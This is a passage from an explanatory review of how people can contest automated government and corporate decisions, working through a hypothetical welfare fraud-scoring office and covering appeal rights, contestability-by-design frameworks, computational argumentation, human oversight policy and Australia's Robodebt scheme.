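Kaminski and Urban wrote when American proposals for regulating AI concentrated on system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments. They argue for adding an individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process. System-wide measures necessarily rely on averages. An auditor might accept a fraud system whose flags are right 80% of the time, but the 100 people it wrongly flags have not agreed to bear its errors. Critics can reply that an office would help more people by spending its money on a better system than by spending it on appeals. Whether it would depends partly on how many people appeal and how their appeals are decided.

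### Evidence on outcomes and perceived fairness

Stewart analysed 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in fields including employment, housing, credit and government benefits. Courts, regulators or the parties had resolved 120 of them, and the people challenging the system succeeded in 102. Success went together with access to evidence about the system:

| Access to evidence | Resolved cases | Successful | Success rate |
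|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51 | 45 | 88% |
| Partial | 58 | 56 | 97% |
| None | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Full access appears to do worse than partial access because of six cases against online platforms. All six failed because Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability regardless of the evidence against them. Evidence is therefore not enough if the law gives people no claim.

These figures do not show that access to evidence caused the successes, and Stewart attributes much of the difference to selection. Lawyers and agencies tend to pursue strong cases, and the sample came partly from enforcement actions and press investigations. Some of the association may also come from how Stewart coded borderline cases, recording partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system and no access if their claims stayed general. People with a strong case are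 more likely to make specific claims, and so to be recorded as having partial access.

The 85% overall success rate does not apply to appeals against a welfare office. Stewart lists administrative appeals, which a benefits claimant would use, among the cases the sample may miss. There seem to be no comparable figures on who appeals against automated benefits decisions or how often they win.

There is better evidence on how people feel about a right to appeal. The doctoral thesis *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) includes an online experiment that compared explanations, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations and appeals made participants see the decision process as fairer, but the experiment found no evidence that human oversight did.

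A later study in the thesis did find that human intervention had a positive effect. People's views depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where its data came from. Saying only that "a human oversees this system" may therefore be too vague to reassure anyone. Yurrita Semperena concludes that human intervention should mean more than having an official make the final decision.

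Perceived fairness is a limited measure of success because an office could raise it by offering an appeal that almost never changes a decision, at least until people found out. The experiment supports offering a right to contest to people who care about having a say, but it cannot show how many wrong decisions the right would correct.

### How many claimants an appeal helps

In the benefits case, 70 people remain wrongly suspended each month after the caseworker's review. If 20% of them (14 people) appeal and half of those appeals succeed, seven get their money back and 63 do not. The table shows the results for other rates.

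| Share who appeal | Share of appeals that succeed | People helped | People still wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 7 | 63 |
| 20% | 100% | 14 | 56 |
| 60% | 50% | 21 | 49 |
| 100% | 50% | 35 | 35 |

Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would help only 14 people if only one in five people appealed. At these rates, halving the number of wrong flags would spare 35 people a wrongful suspension, five times as many as the appeals help, so the critics are right about which measure helps more people. But the other 35 would still need a way to get their money back, so a more accurate system does not replace the right to contest.

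A low number of appeals can also mislead the office about its system. After the caseworker's review, the office suspends 450 people, of whom 380 committed fraud. If none of the 380 wins an appeal, the office reverses seven suspensions, or less than 2%. A manager could present this as proof that the system is accurate, although almost 16% of the suspensions are wrong.

People who appeal successfully also have to wait. If an appeal takes eight weeks and the benefit is €200 a week, each of the seven goes without €1,600 during the appeal. The office could continue payments during an appeal, but this would give the 380 a reason to appeal too. If all of them did, the office would pay them €608,000 over the eight weeks and then have to try to recover it.

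### Unequal ability to appeal

The most serious objection to relying on appeals is that they place the heaviest burden on the people least able to make them. A claimant has to read an official letter, collect documents and meet a deadline, possibly while struggling to pay the rent. According to Pursuit, respondents to the Australian government's 2019 consultation on its AI ethics framework acknowledged that people differ in their ability to contest decisions, and concluded that the process should be accessible and not the only safeguard. Lawfare also points to the imbalance in resources between citizens and the government. Levesque (2024) uses the term "analog privilege" for elites' exemption from automated treatment, such as human review of online content for a select few.

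The average appeal rate of 20% can hide a large difference between people who have help and people who don't. Suppose 20 of the 70 people have a relative or adviser who can help them, and 10 of those 20 appeal, but only four of the other 50 do. If half the appeals in each group succeed, the office restores payments to five of the 20 people with help (25%) and two of the 50 without (4%). In practice the gap would probably be wider, because good advice also improves the chance of winning.

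Defenders of the right can answer that people do not have to contest decisions alone. In interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals, Yurrita Semperena found that people's ability to contest depended partly on officials and third parties. An advice service might therefore help more than a simpler form. If the service raised the appeal rate among the 50 people without help to 50%, about 12 of them would get their payments back instead of two.

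A group can also bring a challenge on behalf of many people, as the French human rights association did for Uber drivers. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation*, a 2026 law review article, argues that AI policy needs to pay particular attention to class actions, because liability rules achieve little unless somebody enforces them. Group challenges suit automated decisions because a system repeats the same error across thousands of cases. A public body can also bring a case on behalf of a group. Stewart describes one in which the American employment regulator accused iTutorGroup of using hiring software that rejected older applicants. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023.

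In the benefits case, suppose that of the 63 people whom individual appeals do not help, 40 lost their payments because they share a name with someone else. A claimants' association that noticed the pattern could ask a court to make the office recheck every suspension based on a matching name. All 40 could get their money back, including those who never opened the letter. A group challenge to name matching would not uncover the problems of the other 23, which are particular to each person, such as the money for the funeral.

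Group action is also slow. The Uber complaint took six years to produce a fine, and claimants still have to pay rent during that time. An association can see a pattern only after it learns of several similar cases, so it depends on individual claimants receiving notice and reasons they can understand.

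## Designing systems so that people can challenge them

Contestability by design means building a system so that people can challenge it, and so that it can change in response, throughout its life. A right to contest applies once there is a decision, and a deployer can honour it by opening a complaints desk and leaving the software alone. If a claimants' association wins its case over name matching, for example, it can make the welfare office recheck 40 suspensions, but the software will keep matching people by name until somebody rewrites it. Contestability by design starts earlier, when the office plans the system. Someone has to decide then, for example, that the system will record what caused each flag, because nobody can properly reconsider a flag without knowing its cause.

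Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, distinguish contestability from recourse and appeal. Recourse means getting a different result by changing the input data, as when a borrower pays off a debt and applies again. It doesn't help a claimant who was mistaken for someone with the same name, because they have done nothing they could change. An appeal argues that a decision is faulty, but like recourse, it only responds to the system's output.

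### From human intervention to argument

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, presented contestability by design as a response to weaknesses in the legal right to human intervention, such as its uncertain scope and the biases of the people who intervene. Almada concluded that the means to contest decisions must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life. The minimum standard, as quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), was only that users and third parties can "effectively seek human intervention" in a decision, so a button that reliably reaches a caseworker might be enough.

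Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that contesting a decision requires a defined point of disagreement, a hearing for both sides, evidence and an impartial judgment, so an official's second look at the file is not enough. The word "contest" comes from Roman law, where the parties called witnesses to fix the terms of their dispute before a judge decided it.

Sarra also distinguishes how a system reached a result from why the result is justified. A claimant who was confused with a namesake mainly needs to know how, because that will reveal the wrong record. Someone who loses a month's rent over an undeclared €40 needs the office to defend its rule, which a description of the software cannot do. What the office has to explain depends on the objection, so it cannot write a complete explanation in advance. It needs staff who can answer for its basic choices, including the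 use of an opaque model.

### The framework of features and practices

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) organises the ideas in this literature by who would use them and when. Besides the AI system, the framework includes developers, human controllers (such as the benefits caseworker), decision subjects and third parties. The table applies the framework's five system features to the welfare office.

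| Feature | Who uses it | Example in the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers create them to constrain the system | The software cannot stop a payment if the identity numbers differ |
| Interactive controls | Reviewers and decision subjects correct a decision or add information to it | A claimant attaches a note that the €3,000 paid for a funeral |
| Explanations | Decision subjects learn what led to the decision | A message names the wage record behind the flag |
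| Intervention requests | Decision subjects, or third parties acting for them, appeal to a reviewer | An advice service books a call with a caseworker |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and third parties examine the whole system | The office publishes error rates and documents how the code applies benefits law |

A second system outside the deployer's control can also serve as a safeguard. For example, an ombudsman could use one to check every case the first system flags, and send any case where the two disagree to a caseworker.

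The framework adds six development practices. While the office is still deciding what the system is for, it should anticipate harms and make contestability a condition for accepting the finished product. Alfrink calls such measures ex-ante safeguards. For design and the choice of training data, the framework recommends "agonistic" development, in which developers treat conflict with the people affected as useful and let them argue about how the system represents them. Quality assurance during building and testing keeps the work focused on those people's needs. After launch, quality assurance means monitoring the system for bias and misuse, and using corrections and appeals to improve it. Risk mitigation, such as teaching users about the system's limits, and third-party oversight continue throughout.

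Feedback after launch most distinguishes this approach from a good complaints desk. Without it, the office could reverse the same error every month and never fix the cause. But the framework sets no minimum, so an office could publish excellent documentation, offer no way to reach a caseworker and still claim one of the five features. Yurrita and colleagues also point out that the framework came from a literature review and isn't based on empirical evidence of what decision subjects need.

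### Asking claimants before suspending them

Suppose the developers change the system so that payments continue for two weeks after a flag and the claimant receives a message: "The tax authority recorded €900 in wages from a bakery in March under your name. Are these wages yours?" The claimant can answer yes or no, add an explanation or call the office. The caseworker spends 20 minutes on each case with a reply and the usual four minutes on each of the rest.

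If 70 of the 100 wrongly flagged claimants reply, and the caseworker clears 90% of them, 63 people keep their payments. The caseworker still finds 30% of the errors among the 30 who do not reply, and so clears another nine people. The office then wrongly suspends 28 people a month instead of 70. At the rates assumed earlier, appeals after suspension helped only seven people, who waited eight weeks for their money.

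The result depends heavily on how many people reply. If only 20 of the 100 replied, the office would still wrongly suspend 58. Answering one question is easier than writing an appeal, so the reply rate should be higher than the appeal rate, but the office would have to measure it. The result also depends on how the office treats people who don't reply. Michigan's MIDAS system treated unanswered questionnaires as grounds for taking people's money, and a badly designed version of this message could lead to the same outcome.

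The replies also help the office improve the system. If 40 of the 63 successful replies concern namesakes, the developers have 40 documented errors within a month and a strong reason to match records by identity number.

### What a system has to reveal

The information a claimant needs depends on what they want to challenge. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things a claimant can challenge: an output, the reasoning that produced it for a particular person, and the model as a whole.

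A bank's lending rule illustrates different ways to challenge an automated decision. The bank lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. An applicant whose employer encouraged them to take a break for training can challenge a refusal with evidence of that encouragement. An applicant who took parental leave may want to dispute the inference that a career break means they were not continuously employed, but they first need to see that the system made it. Many explanation tools only list the factors that influenced a result, so they would name career breaks without showing how the model used them. A regulator could object to the bank's definition of continuous employment without referring to any applicant.

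Leofante and colleagues conclude that a contestable system needs explanations, a way for the two sides to interact, and a means of redress, and that the challenger must give grounds. In the bank's case, redress could mean adding exceptions for training and parental leave. The explanations should be faithful, meaning they reflect the model's real reasoning. Otherwise a claimant might refute a reason that played no part in the decision.

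### Checking a black box from outside

Sometimes nobody can give a faithful explanation of a decision, because the model is too complex or its owner keeps it secret. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking whether a contested decision followed the rules, which does not require seeing inside the model. Developers and lawyers first collect the laws and standards that apply to the system. They turn these into concrete requirements, then write the requirements in a formal language that a computer can check. After discussion with those involved, ideally including users and regulators, the formal requirements become the organisation's "compliance contract".

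Aler Tubella and colleagues use the example of the airline Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa first said that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority cleared the airline of wrongdoing but held that automation made no difference to its assessment. The researchers turn the authority's concerns into two rules that can be checked. The airline must sell all the seats in a cheaper price tier before it opens a more expensive one, and prices in a tier may not differ by more than 30% from their average on the same route and day over the previous five years.

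To apply such rules later, the organisation must record the inputs, the relevant circumstances and the version of the software that made the decision. A welfare office could adopt the rule that a payment may be stopped only if the identity number on the wage record matches the claimant's. A computer could check this instantly, and every suspension based on a namesake's wage record would fail the check.

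A rule against disproportionate hardship would be much harder to formalise. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where regulation is clear and depends little on the outside world, and they note that keeping exhaustive records may conflict with privacy. A decision can also comply with a bad contract. If the office's contract allowed matching by name, every resulting wrongful suspension would pass the check, so claimants would need some way to challenge the contract itself.

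### Reasons that attack and defend one another

Computational argumentation is a branch of AI that represents information as arguments, records which ones attack or support others, and calculates which conclusions to accept. In a simple version, an argument is accepted if every argument that attacks it is rejected. The table shows how a dispute in the benefits case unfolds.

| New argument | What it attacks | Does the suspension stand? |
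|---|---|---|
| A. Office: stop the payment, because the tax record shows undeclared wages | Nothing | Yes |
| B. Claimant: those wages belong to a namesake with a different identity number | A | No |
| C. Office: the employer mistyped the number, since the address is the claimant's | B | Yes |
| D. Claimant: I moved out in January, and my son, who has the same name, still lives there | C | No |

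Nothing attacks D, so C is rejected, B is accepted again and the suspension fails. The claimant can see which point to answer at each stage, whereas with an ordinary appeal form they have to guess what will convince the office.

Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, set out such a dialogue between an organisation and the person affected. People may object, among other things, that a decision is unfair, contains a factual error, applies the wrong norm or treats them differently from someone in the same position. Bare assertions are the weakest arguments, and arguments based on the system's input data, such as an identity card, are generally the strongest. The appeal ends when one side has no strong enough argument left. This ranking is awkward for benefits claimants, because the mistaken tax record is also input data. Under this scheme, claimants can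 dispute factual errors in the record, but they have to overcome the kind of argument that usually wins.

Other systems give arguments numerical strengths. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) give each argument a base score *v* between 0 and 1. If its support exceeds the attacks on it by *d*, its strength becomes *v* + (1 − *v*)*d*. If the attacks exceed the support by *d*, the strength becomes *v*(1 − *d*).

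Suppose "suspend the payment" starts at 0.5 and the wage record supports it with a strength of 0.8, which raises its score to 0.9. The claimant then replies that the identity number is different, and this reply has a strength of 0.9. If the developers attach the reply to the suspension, the attack exceeds the support by 0.1 and the score falls to 0.45. If they attach it to the wage record instead, the record's strength falls to 0.08, but the suspension still scores 0.54. An office that suspends payments when this score is above 0.5 would clear the claimant under the first arrangement and suspend the payment under the second, on the same evidence. People need to be able to challenge the structure and the scores as well as the facts.

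### Changing the model as well as the case

With most of these methods, a successful challenge corrects one decision but leaves the model unchanged. Dejl and colleagues built ArgEval to address this. A large language model reads policy documents and drafts general arguments for and against each option, along with the conditions under which each argument applies. For a new case, the language model only extracts the facts, and a fixed formula calculates the result. Because cases share these arguments, correcting an argument also affects every later case to which it applies.

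The researchers tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines and 360 generated patient descriptions. For one patient, ArgEval ranked surgery and an unsuitable course of radiotherapy above a suitable drug. They adjusted the strength of several arguments about the radiotherapy and clarified the descriptions of two facts relevant to surgery. Across all 360 patients, the share of recommendations that matched the reference answers rose from 80% to 88%.

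This is good evidence that one challenge can improve other decisions, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers made the corrections themselves, and the patients differed in only five characteristics, whereas benefits claimants vary far more. A third of the patients had a tumour in the thalamus, the location that had caused the mistake about surgery, so one correction could help many cases. A language model that simply read the guidelines and scored each treatment also reached 88%, so ArgEval's advantages were that people could inspect and correct its reasoning and that it needed much less computation.

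People can sometimes correct models that do not use explicit arguments. Leofante and colleagues describe FIND, a tool that shows the words that parts of a text classifier respond to. Users can disable the parts that rely on irrelevant or biased patterns, and fine-tuning then adjusts the model to work without those parts.

Two research agendas from 2026, neither yet a finished system, would let people and AI systems argue about a case before anyone decides it. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems present competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation. The caseworker might see "undeclared work", "namesake" and "employer's error" side by side. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes AI agents that would reason with people and revise their conclusions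 in response.

### Evidence from users

Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-term visitors. Each received a mock letter from their own city warning them about illegal renting and a possible fine of up to €21,750. The letter disclosed that the city used an AI system, and it gave them six weeks to object by telephone. The researchers based the scenario on a system that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed as of January 2024.

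Participants wanted help understanding and challenging the decision, including from others in the same position, and they wanted to know who was responsible. For the welfare office, this suggests that the message about the bakery should include a telephone number and the name of an advice service. But participants were imagining a dispute, so the interviews do not show whether meeting these requests would correct more errors. Landlords facing a fine may also have different needs from claimants who cannot pay their rent.

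Research on existing appeal procedures supports some of the same conclusions. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, cite a study in which social media users complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no access to a human. According to *Designing for Contestation*, 245 users in that study had chosen not to appeal, some because they did not know how or expected no response.

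The technical work is mostly at an earlier stage. The compliance contract is a proposal, and Aler Tubella and colleagues call for real-world implementations. Dignum and colleagues report a prototype that arbitrates disputes automatically. ArgEval works on generated cases, but Dejl and colleagues leave user studies for future research. Leofante and colleagues expect that combining the separate techniques into a complete contestable system will take considerable engineering.

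### Gaming, cost and the limits of the menu

People who committed fraud may use the same tools. If half of the 400 fraudulent claimants denied that the wages were theirs, the caseworker would have 200 false denials to examine. A denial should therefore prompt a check with the bakery, but should not clear anyone by itself. Publishing the whole model could also help people avoid detection, so under Alfrink's framework, trusted intermediaries would inspect sensitive material in a secure environment.

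Gaming is more dangerous when a challenge can change the model, because a false argument that succeeds once could then help everyone who commits the same fraud. The office should test each proposed change on past cases before it takes effect, and give someone the authority to reject it.

The caseworker would also need about 105 hours a month instead of 33 to handle 270 replies at 20 minutes each and 230 unanswered messages at four minutes each. The office would still have to recover the €160,000 paid to fraudulent claimants during the two weeks. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest saving money by checking compliance only when somebody contests a decision. But this leaves errors undetected among people who never complain, so an office that chose it should also check a random sample of decisions.

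Automating the disputes would be cheaper still. Lyons and colleagues warn that an interface without human contact could seem less fair, though they also think sending every dispute to court would overwhelm the system. Sarra doubts that a machine can properly settle a challenge, for reasons close to the argument from individual justice. This objection is stronger against a system that decides appeals than against software that arranges the arguments for a caseworker. Such software could flag that nobody has answered the claimant's evidence about the identity number and leave the judgment to the caseworker.

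The hardest problem is that designers decide what people may challenge. If the only possible replies are "yes, these wages are mine" and "no, they are not", a claimant who earned €40 and forgot to declare it cannot explain that they will be evicted without the benefit. Dignum and colleagues acknowledge that automatic arbitration needs a strict list of permitted arguments, and say that people could contest the list too. But in a welfare office, the managers who wrote the list would probably also judge challenges to it. A box for other objections helps only if someone who can change the rules reads the responses.

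Yurrita and colleagues note that people may want to contest a system's goals, or whether the decision should be automated at all. A claimant can use the features in Alfrink's framework to show that a flag is wrong, and even to get the matching rule changed, but only the people who decide whether the office uses fraud scores can switch the system off.

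## Institutional and public control over whether and how to automate

In most welfare offices, managers and ministers decide whether to use a fraud score, and claimants find out later by letter. Under institutional oversight, organisations, regulators or the public control whether and how an office uses a system, rather than checking individual outputs. The guidelines' human-in-command form of oversight also covers this choice, but lets the organisation make it alone. Supporters of institutional oversight want the organisation to justify the choice to outsiders first.

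### What oversight policies assume

Green reached this view after surveying 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. These were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty of the 41 restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that staff have discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven, including the 2019 guidelines, call for "meaningful" human input.

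All these policies assume that reviewers can tell a good output from a bad one. Green finds little evidence that they can, and some evidence that discretion can make decisions worse. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

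The survey is not a random sample, so the counts do not show how common each approach is worldwide. Green also accepts that nobody yet knows how far better design could improve reviewers' work. But even a modest failure rate matters if a policy allows an office to use a system only because someone is expected to catch its errors.

Green's second criticism is that oversight policies give false reassurance. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, it relied on their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and courts have no reason to use it if it never does.

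Oversight can also shift blame to front-line staff. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to put the system into use.

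Better reviewers would not fully answer this criticism, because even perfect checking does not settle whether the police should use face recognition at all. Green thinks reliable reviewers would make such a system harder to oppose.

### Justification before use

Green proposes that a public agency justify a high-stakes system in writing and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. The agency must first show that the system does not cross a "red line", such as violating fundamental rights. It then considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests for the task and is open to inspection, and higher-stakes decisions require a higher standard.

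| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides mostly or entirely by itself | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

In the benefits case, the office could automate the comparison of two identity numbers because it requires almost no discretion. Deciding whether to stop a family's income requires a great deal of discretion, so people should make that decision. The office could show them a fraud score only if tests found that it improved their decisions.

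If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they perform together. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the staff who will do the work. The agency must also plan how to monitor the staff and the algorithm together after launch. The burden of proof is on the agency, so the welfare office could not just state that a caseworker checks every flag. It would have to publish the finding that the caseworker misses 70 out of 100 errors, and the council might well refuse permission as a result.

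For the public stage, Green points to existing procedures. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, need the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology. They must publish a report on the technology's uses, impacts and governance, which the council discusses at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the US procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, invites comments and explains how it took them into account.

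These examples show that the procedure is workable, but Green has no evidence that it leads to fairer decisions. The proposal also covers only government, so a bank's customers would need a regulator to take the council's role.

### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux supports Green's call for evidence but applies the same suspicion to everyone who oversees a system, including auditors and regulators. His 2024 proposal distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is made, such as the benefits caseworker, from those who can only correct it afterwards, such as an auditor or appeal reviewer. Both may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Democracies deal with similar weaknesses in politicians through elections, courts and the separation of powers, and Laux adapts these safeguards into six principles.

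| Principle | How the welfare office could apply it |
|---|---|
| Justification | Publish evidence that its reviewers can find errors |
| Periodical mandates | Replace its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have a panel, instead of one manager, approve changes to the system |
| Limited powers | Let a separate body check the auditor's work |
| Accountability before courts and appeal bodies | Let claimants challenge failures of oversight |
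| Transparency | Explain in plain language how review works and how well it performs |

The principles can conflict. An auditor who hopes for repeat business may be lenient with the office, but one who leaves after three years takes valuable experience with them. Laux also warns that written justifications can create an illusion of certainty. An office can count wrongful suspensions, but it can't prove that its reviewers protect fairness without relying on a disputed idea of what is fair.

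Collective decisions do not always help either. Laux notes that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgements, and suggests adding a third if the aim is greater competence. But if three caseworkers of usual ability judge each flag independently and decide by majority, they clear about 22 of the 100 innocent claimants, fewer than the 30 whom one caseworker clears, because each of them misses most errors. They also clear only three people who committed fraud, instead of 20. A majority vote amplifies its members' tendencies, so the office has to know how good its reviewers are before it combines their judgements.

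Human intervention in a single case therefore depends on the organisation around it. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) write in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, "Human intervention will not work without human governance." They regard intervention less as an individual right than as part of the deployer's duty to demonstrate that it complies with the law. The deployer should use data protection impact assessments to examine human intervention before introducing it and throughout the system's life. If these assessments showed that the welfare office's caseworkers only confirmed flags, the office would have a record of its own failure and could hardly blame the caseworkers.

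The AI Act deals with this only in part. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. In the benefits case, the four-minute limit is part of the context, and the vendor did not set it.

### Robodebt and the averaging rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, shows how much can go wrong before anyone reviews an output. It was meant to recover overpaid benefits and relied heavily on income averaging. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that this assumes stable earnings all year. But many people on benefits have irregular work, and students often earn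 most of their money in the holidays.

Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops working and claims benefits for the other 16, correctly reporting no income. The student owes nothing. But a rule that averages the year's earnings of A$13,000 would assign the student A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the student appears to have been overpaid A$175 in each of the 16 fortnights, or A$2,800 in all. A reviewer who checked the calculation against the rule would find no mistake, because the mistake is in using averaged income.

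A reviewer who could ask for payslips would have found the error. Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records, and the government automated the process by removing those staff from it. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the inquiry's view that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did". The rule was therefore not the only fault, but people could have prevented the harm only by looking for evidence of actual earnings, which would have meant abandoning the rule.

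Having staff check every debt would also have been expensive. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that staff had raised about 20,000 debts a year, while Robodebt raised 20,000 a week. Even at 20 minutes per debt, this would have taken about 180 full-time staff. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, and the government had to repay or write off A$1.75 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation.

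Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Only about one debt in 2,000 reached a tribunal, according to Carney, and the government kept the details of the method secret. In November 2019 the Federal Court held that the debts had no proper legal basis. An average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and the government had wrongly left recipients to disprove the debts.

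The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Its report, as quoted by the legal magazine LSJ, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Several recommendations concern the period before a scheme starts:

- A proposal for a new policy should state whether it needs a change in the law, and any legal advice on that question should accompany it to ministers.
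- Officials should document the assumptions behind expected savings.
- The government should consult advocacy groups and front-line staff.

Once a system is in use, the commission wanted people to have a clear way to seek review, and it wanted experts to have access to the business rules and algorithms. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

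The recommendation on legal advice is the most relevant to Robodebt, because the rule was unlawful from the start. Even with legal advice, secrecy would still have been a problem. The New Daily (2023) reports evidence that officials ignored serious questions and advice about the scheme's legality. Officials find it harder to ignore advice that ministers have also seen, and harder still to defend a published rule that any welfare lawyer can test on a client's payslips.

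### Public scrutiny in Australia in 2025 and 2026

Carney describes several later cases in which Australian public bodies had to explain or change their systems. The clearest involves the Targeted Compliance Framework, which automatically suspended or cancelled unemployment payments when people did not meet their obligations. In April 2022 parliament made cancellation discretionary, but the system kept treating it as mandatory. The department took ten months to pause the penalties after it recognised the problem. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticised the department in August 2025. In December the department promised that public servants would always be involved in decisions on sanctions.

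In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, an algorithm that determines how much help unemployed people receive, much as the Polish profiles did. Its method is secret, there are no data on its accuracy, and people cannot challenge its classification at a tribunal because the law does not treat it as a final decision.

There has been less progress on publication. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, issued a transparency statement on automation in February 2025. Carney finds that the statement identifies only the types of function for which the agency may use automated decisions, so it would not have revealed the averaging rule. In July 2026 the government promised a framework for automated decisions across federal agencies, but gave little detail.

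Outside scrutiny can thus change a system, but in the compliance case it did so after people had lost payments. Green proposes that bodies should have to prove in public that a system works before using it, but none of these bodies had to. Crick reports that the United Kingdom's Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended that the government require prior approval for high-risk systems. This would be closer to Green's proposal, but it is only a recommendation.

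### Removing a fault before review

If one faulty data match causes 50 of the 100 wrong flags in the benefits case, removing it would halve wrongful suspensions from 70 a month to 35. Over a year, 420 more people would keep their payments without having to notice an error, write a letter or wait for an answer.

The improvement could be smaller if most of the errors the caseworker found came from that match. Suppose 20 of the 30 errors found each month came from it. Without the match, the caseworker would find only ten of the other 50, leaving 40 people wrongly suspended. The office should therefore measure the caseworker's performance again after the repair.

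The office could have found the fault before suspending anyone. The faulty match accounts for one flag in ten, so staff checking 50 randomly chosen flags against the original records would have expected to find five caused by it. They would have had about a 97% chance of finding at least two, enough to suggest a pattern. At 20 minutes per file, the check takes less than 17 hours, about half the time the office now spends on review each month.

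### What prior review can miss

The objection that nobody can foresee every harm is correct. A review of the Targeted Compliance Framework at its launch could not have found a conflict that arose only when parliament later changed the law. One answer is to make approval temporary, so that a change in the law, the data or the software triggers a new review. This also fits Green's demand for monitoring after launch.

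Reviewers may also overlook harms that look trivial in any single decision. In the benefits case, an error of €5 per claim would cost claimants €600,000 a year. Carney describes Australian benefit systems that wrongly divided people's earnings between payment periods. The errors were often small each fortnight, but they built up over long periods and produced at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. Carney therefore opposes weaker safeguards for welfare systems whose individual decisions seem to carry little risk, and would base regulation on the harms people suffer.

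More seriously, governments may avoid prior review altogether. Robodebt was expected to save A$4 billion or more, and Carney argues that no government will publicise such a measure before announcing it in the budget. Public hearings before an independent body, similar to those for planning permission, would probably give enough protection, but Carney considers them politically unrealistic, partly because of the cost and delay. A more modest option is to launch each system as a trial that the government can still change, on the understanding that the savings may shrink.

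Carney may be too pessimistic about hearings, since Cambridge requires something similar for surveillance technology. A city council has less money at stake than a national treasury, though. However, if the welfare office had no other way to detect fraud, a six-month review would leave about 2,280 fraudulent claims in payment that the system and caseworker would have stopped. A trial that flags claims without suspending anyone would leave the same number in payment, but it would also produce the evidence that a council would need.

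### Capture and majority approval

The institutions that are supposed to control a system may serve the people who run it. During Robodebt, according to Carney, the government manipulated the tribunal process to avoid accountability, and the ombudsman's office failed to examine whether the scheme was lawful. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that the AI Act's reliance on technical standards and conformity assessments risks shifting regulatory power to private actors.

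Laux's principles partly address this, since several bodies with different interests are harder to capture than a single regulator. Publishing the rules also helps, because it lets claimants' associations and journalists, who do not depend on the office for contracts, scrutinise them. Carney wants a regulator with enforcement powers, and favours a proposal by Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng for a body that would review individual cases and continuously monitor whether systems work as intended. None of this guarantees independence, especially if the government that wants the savings also sets the regulator's budget.

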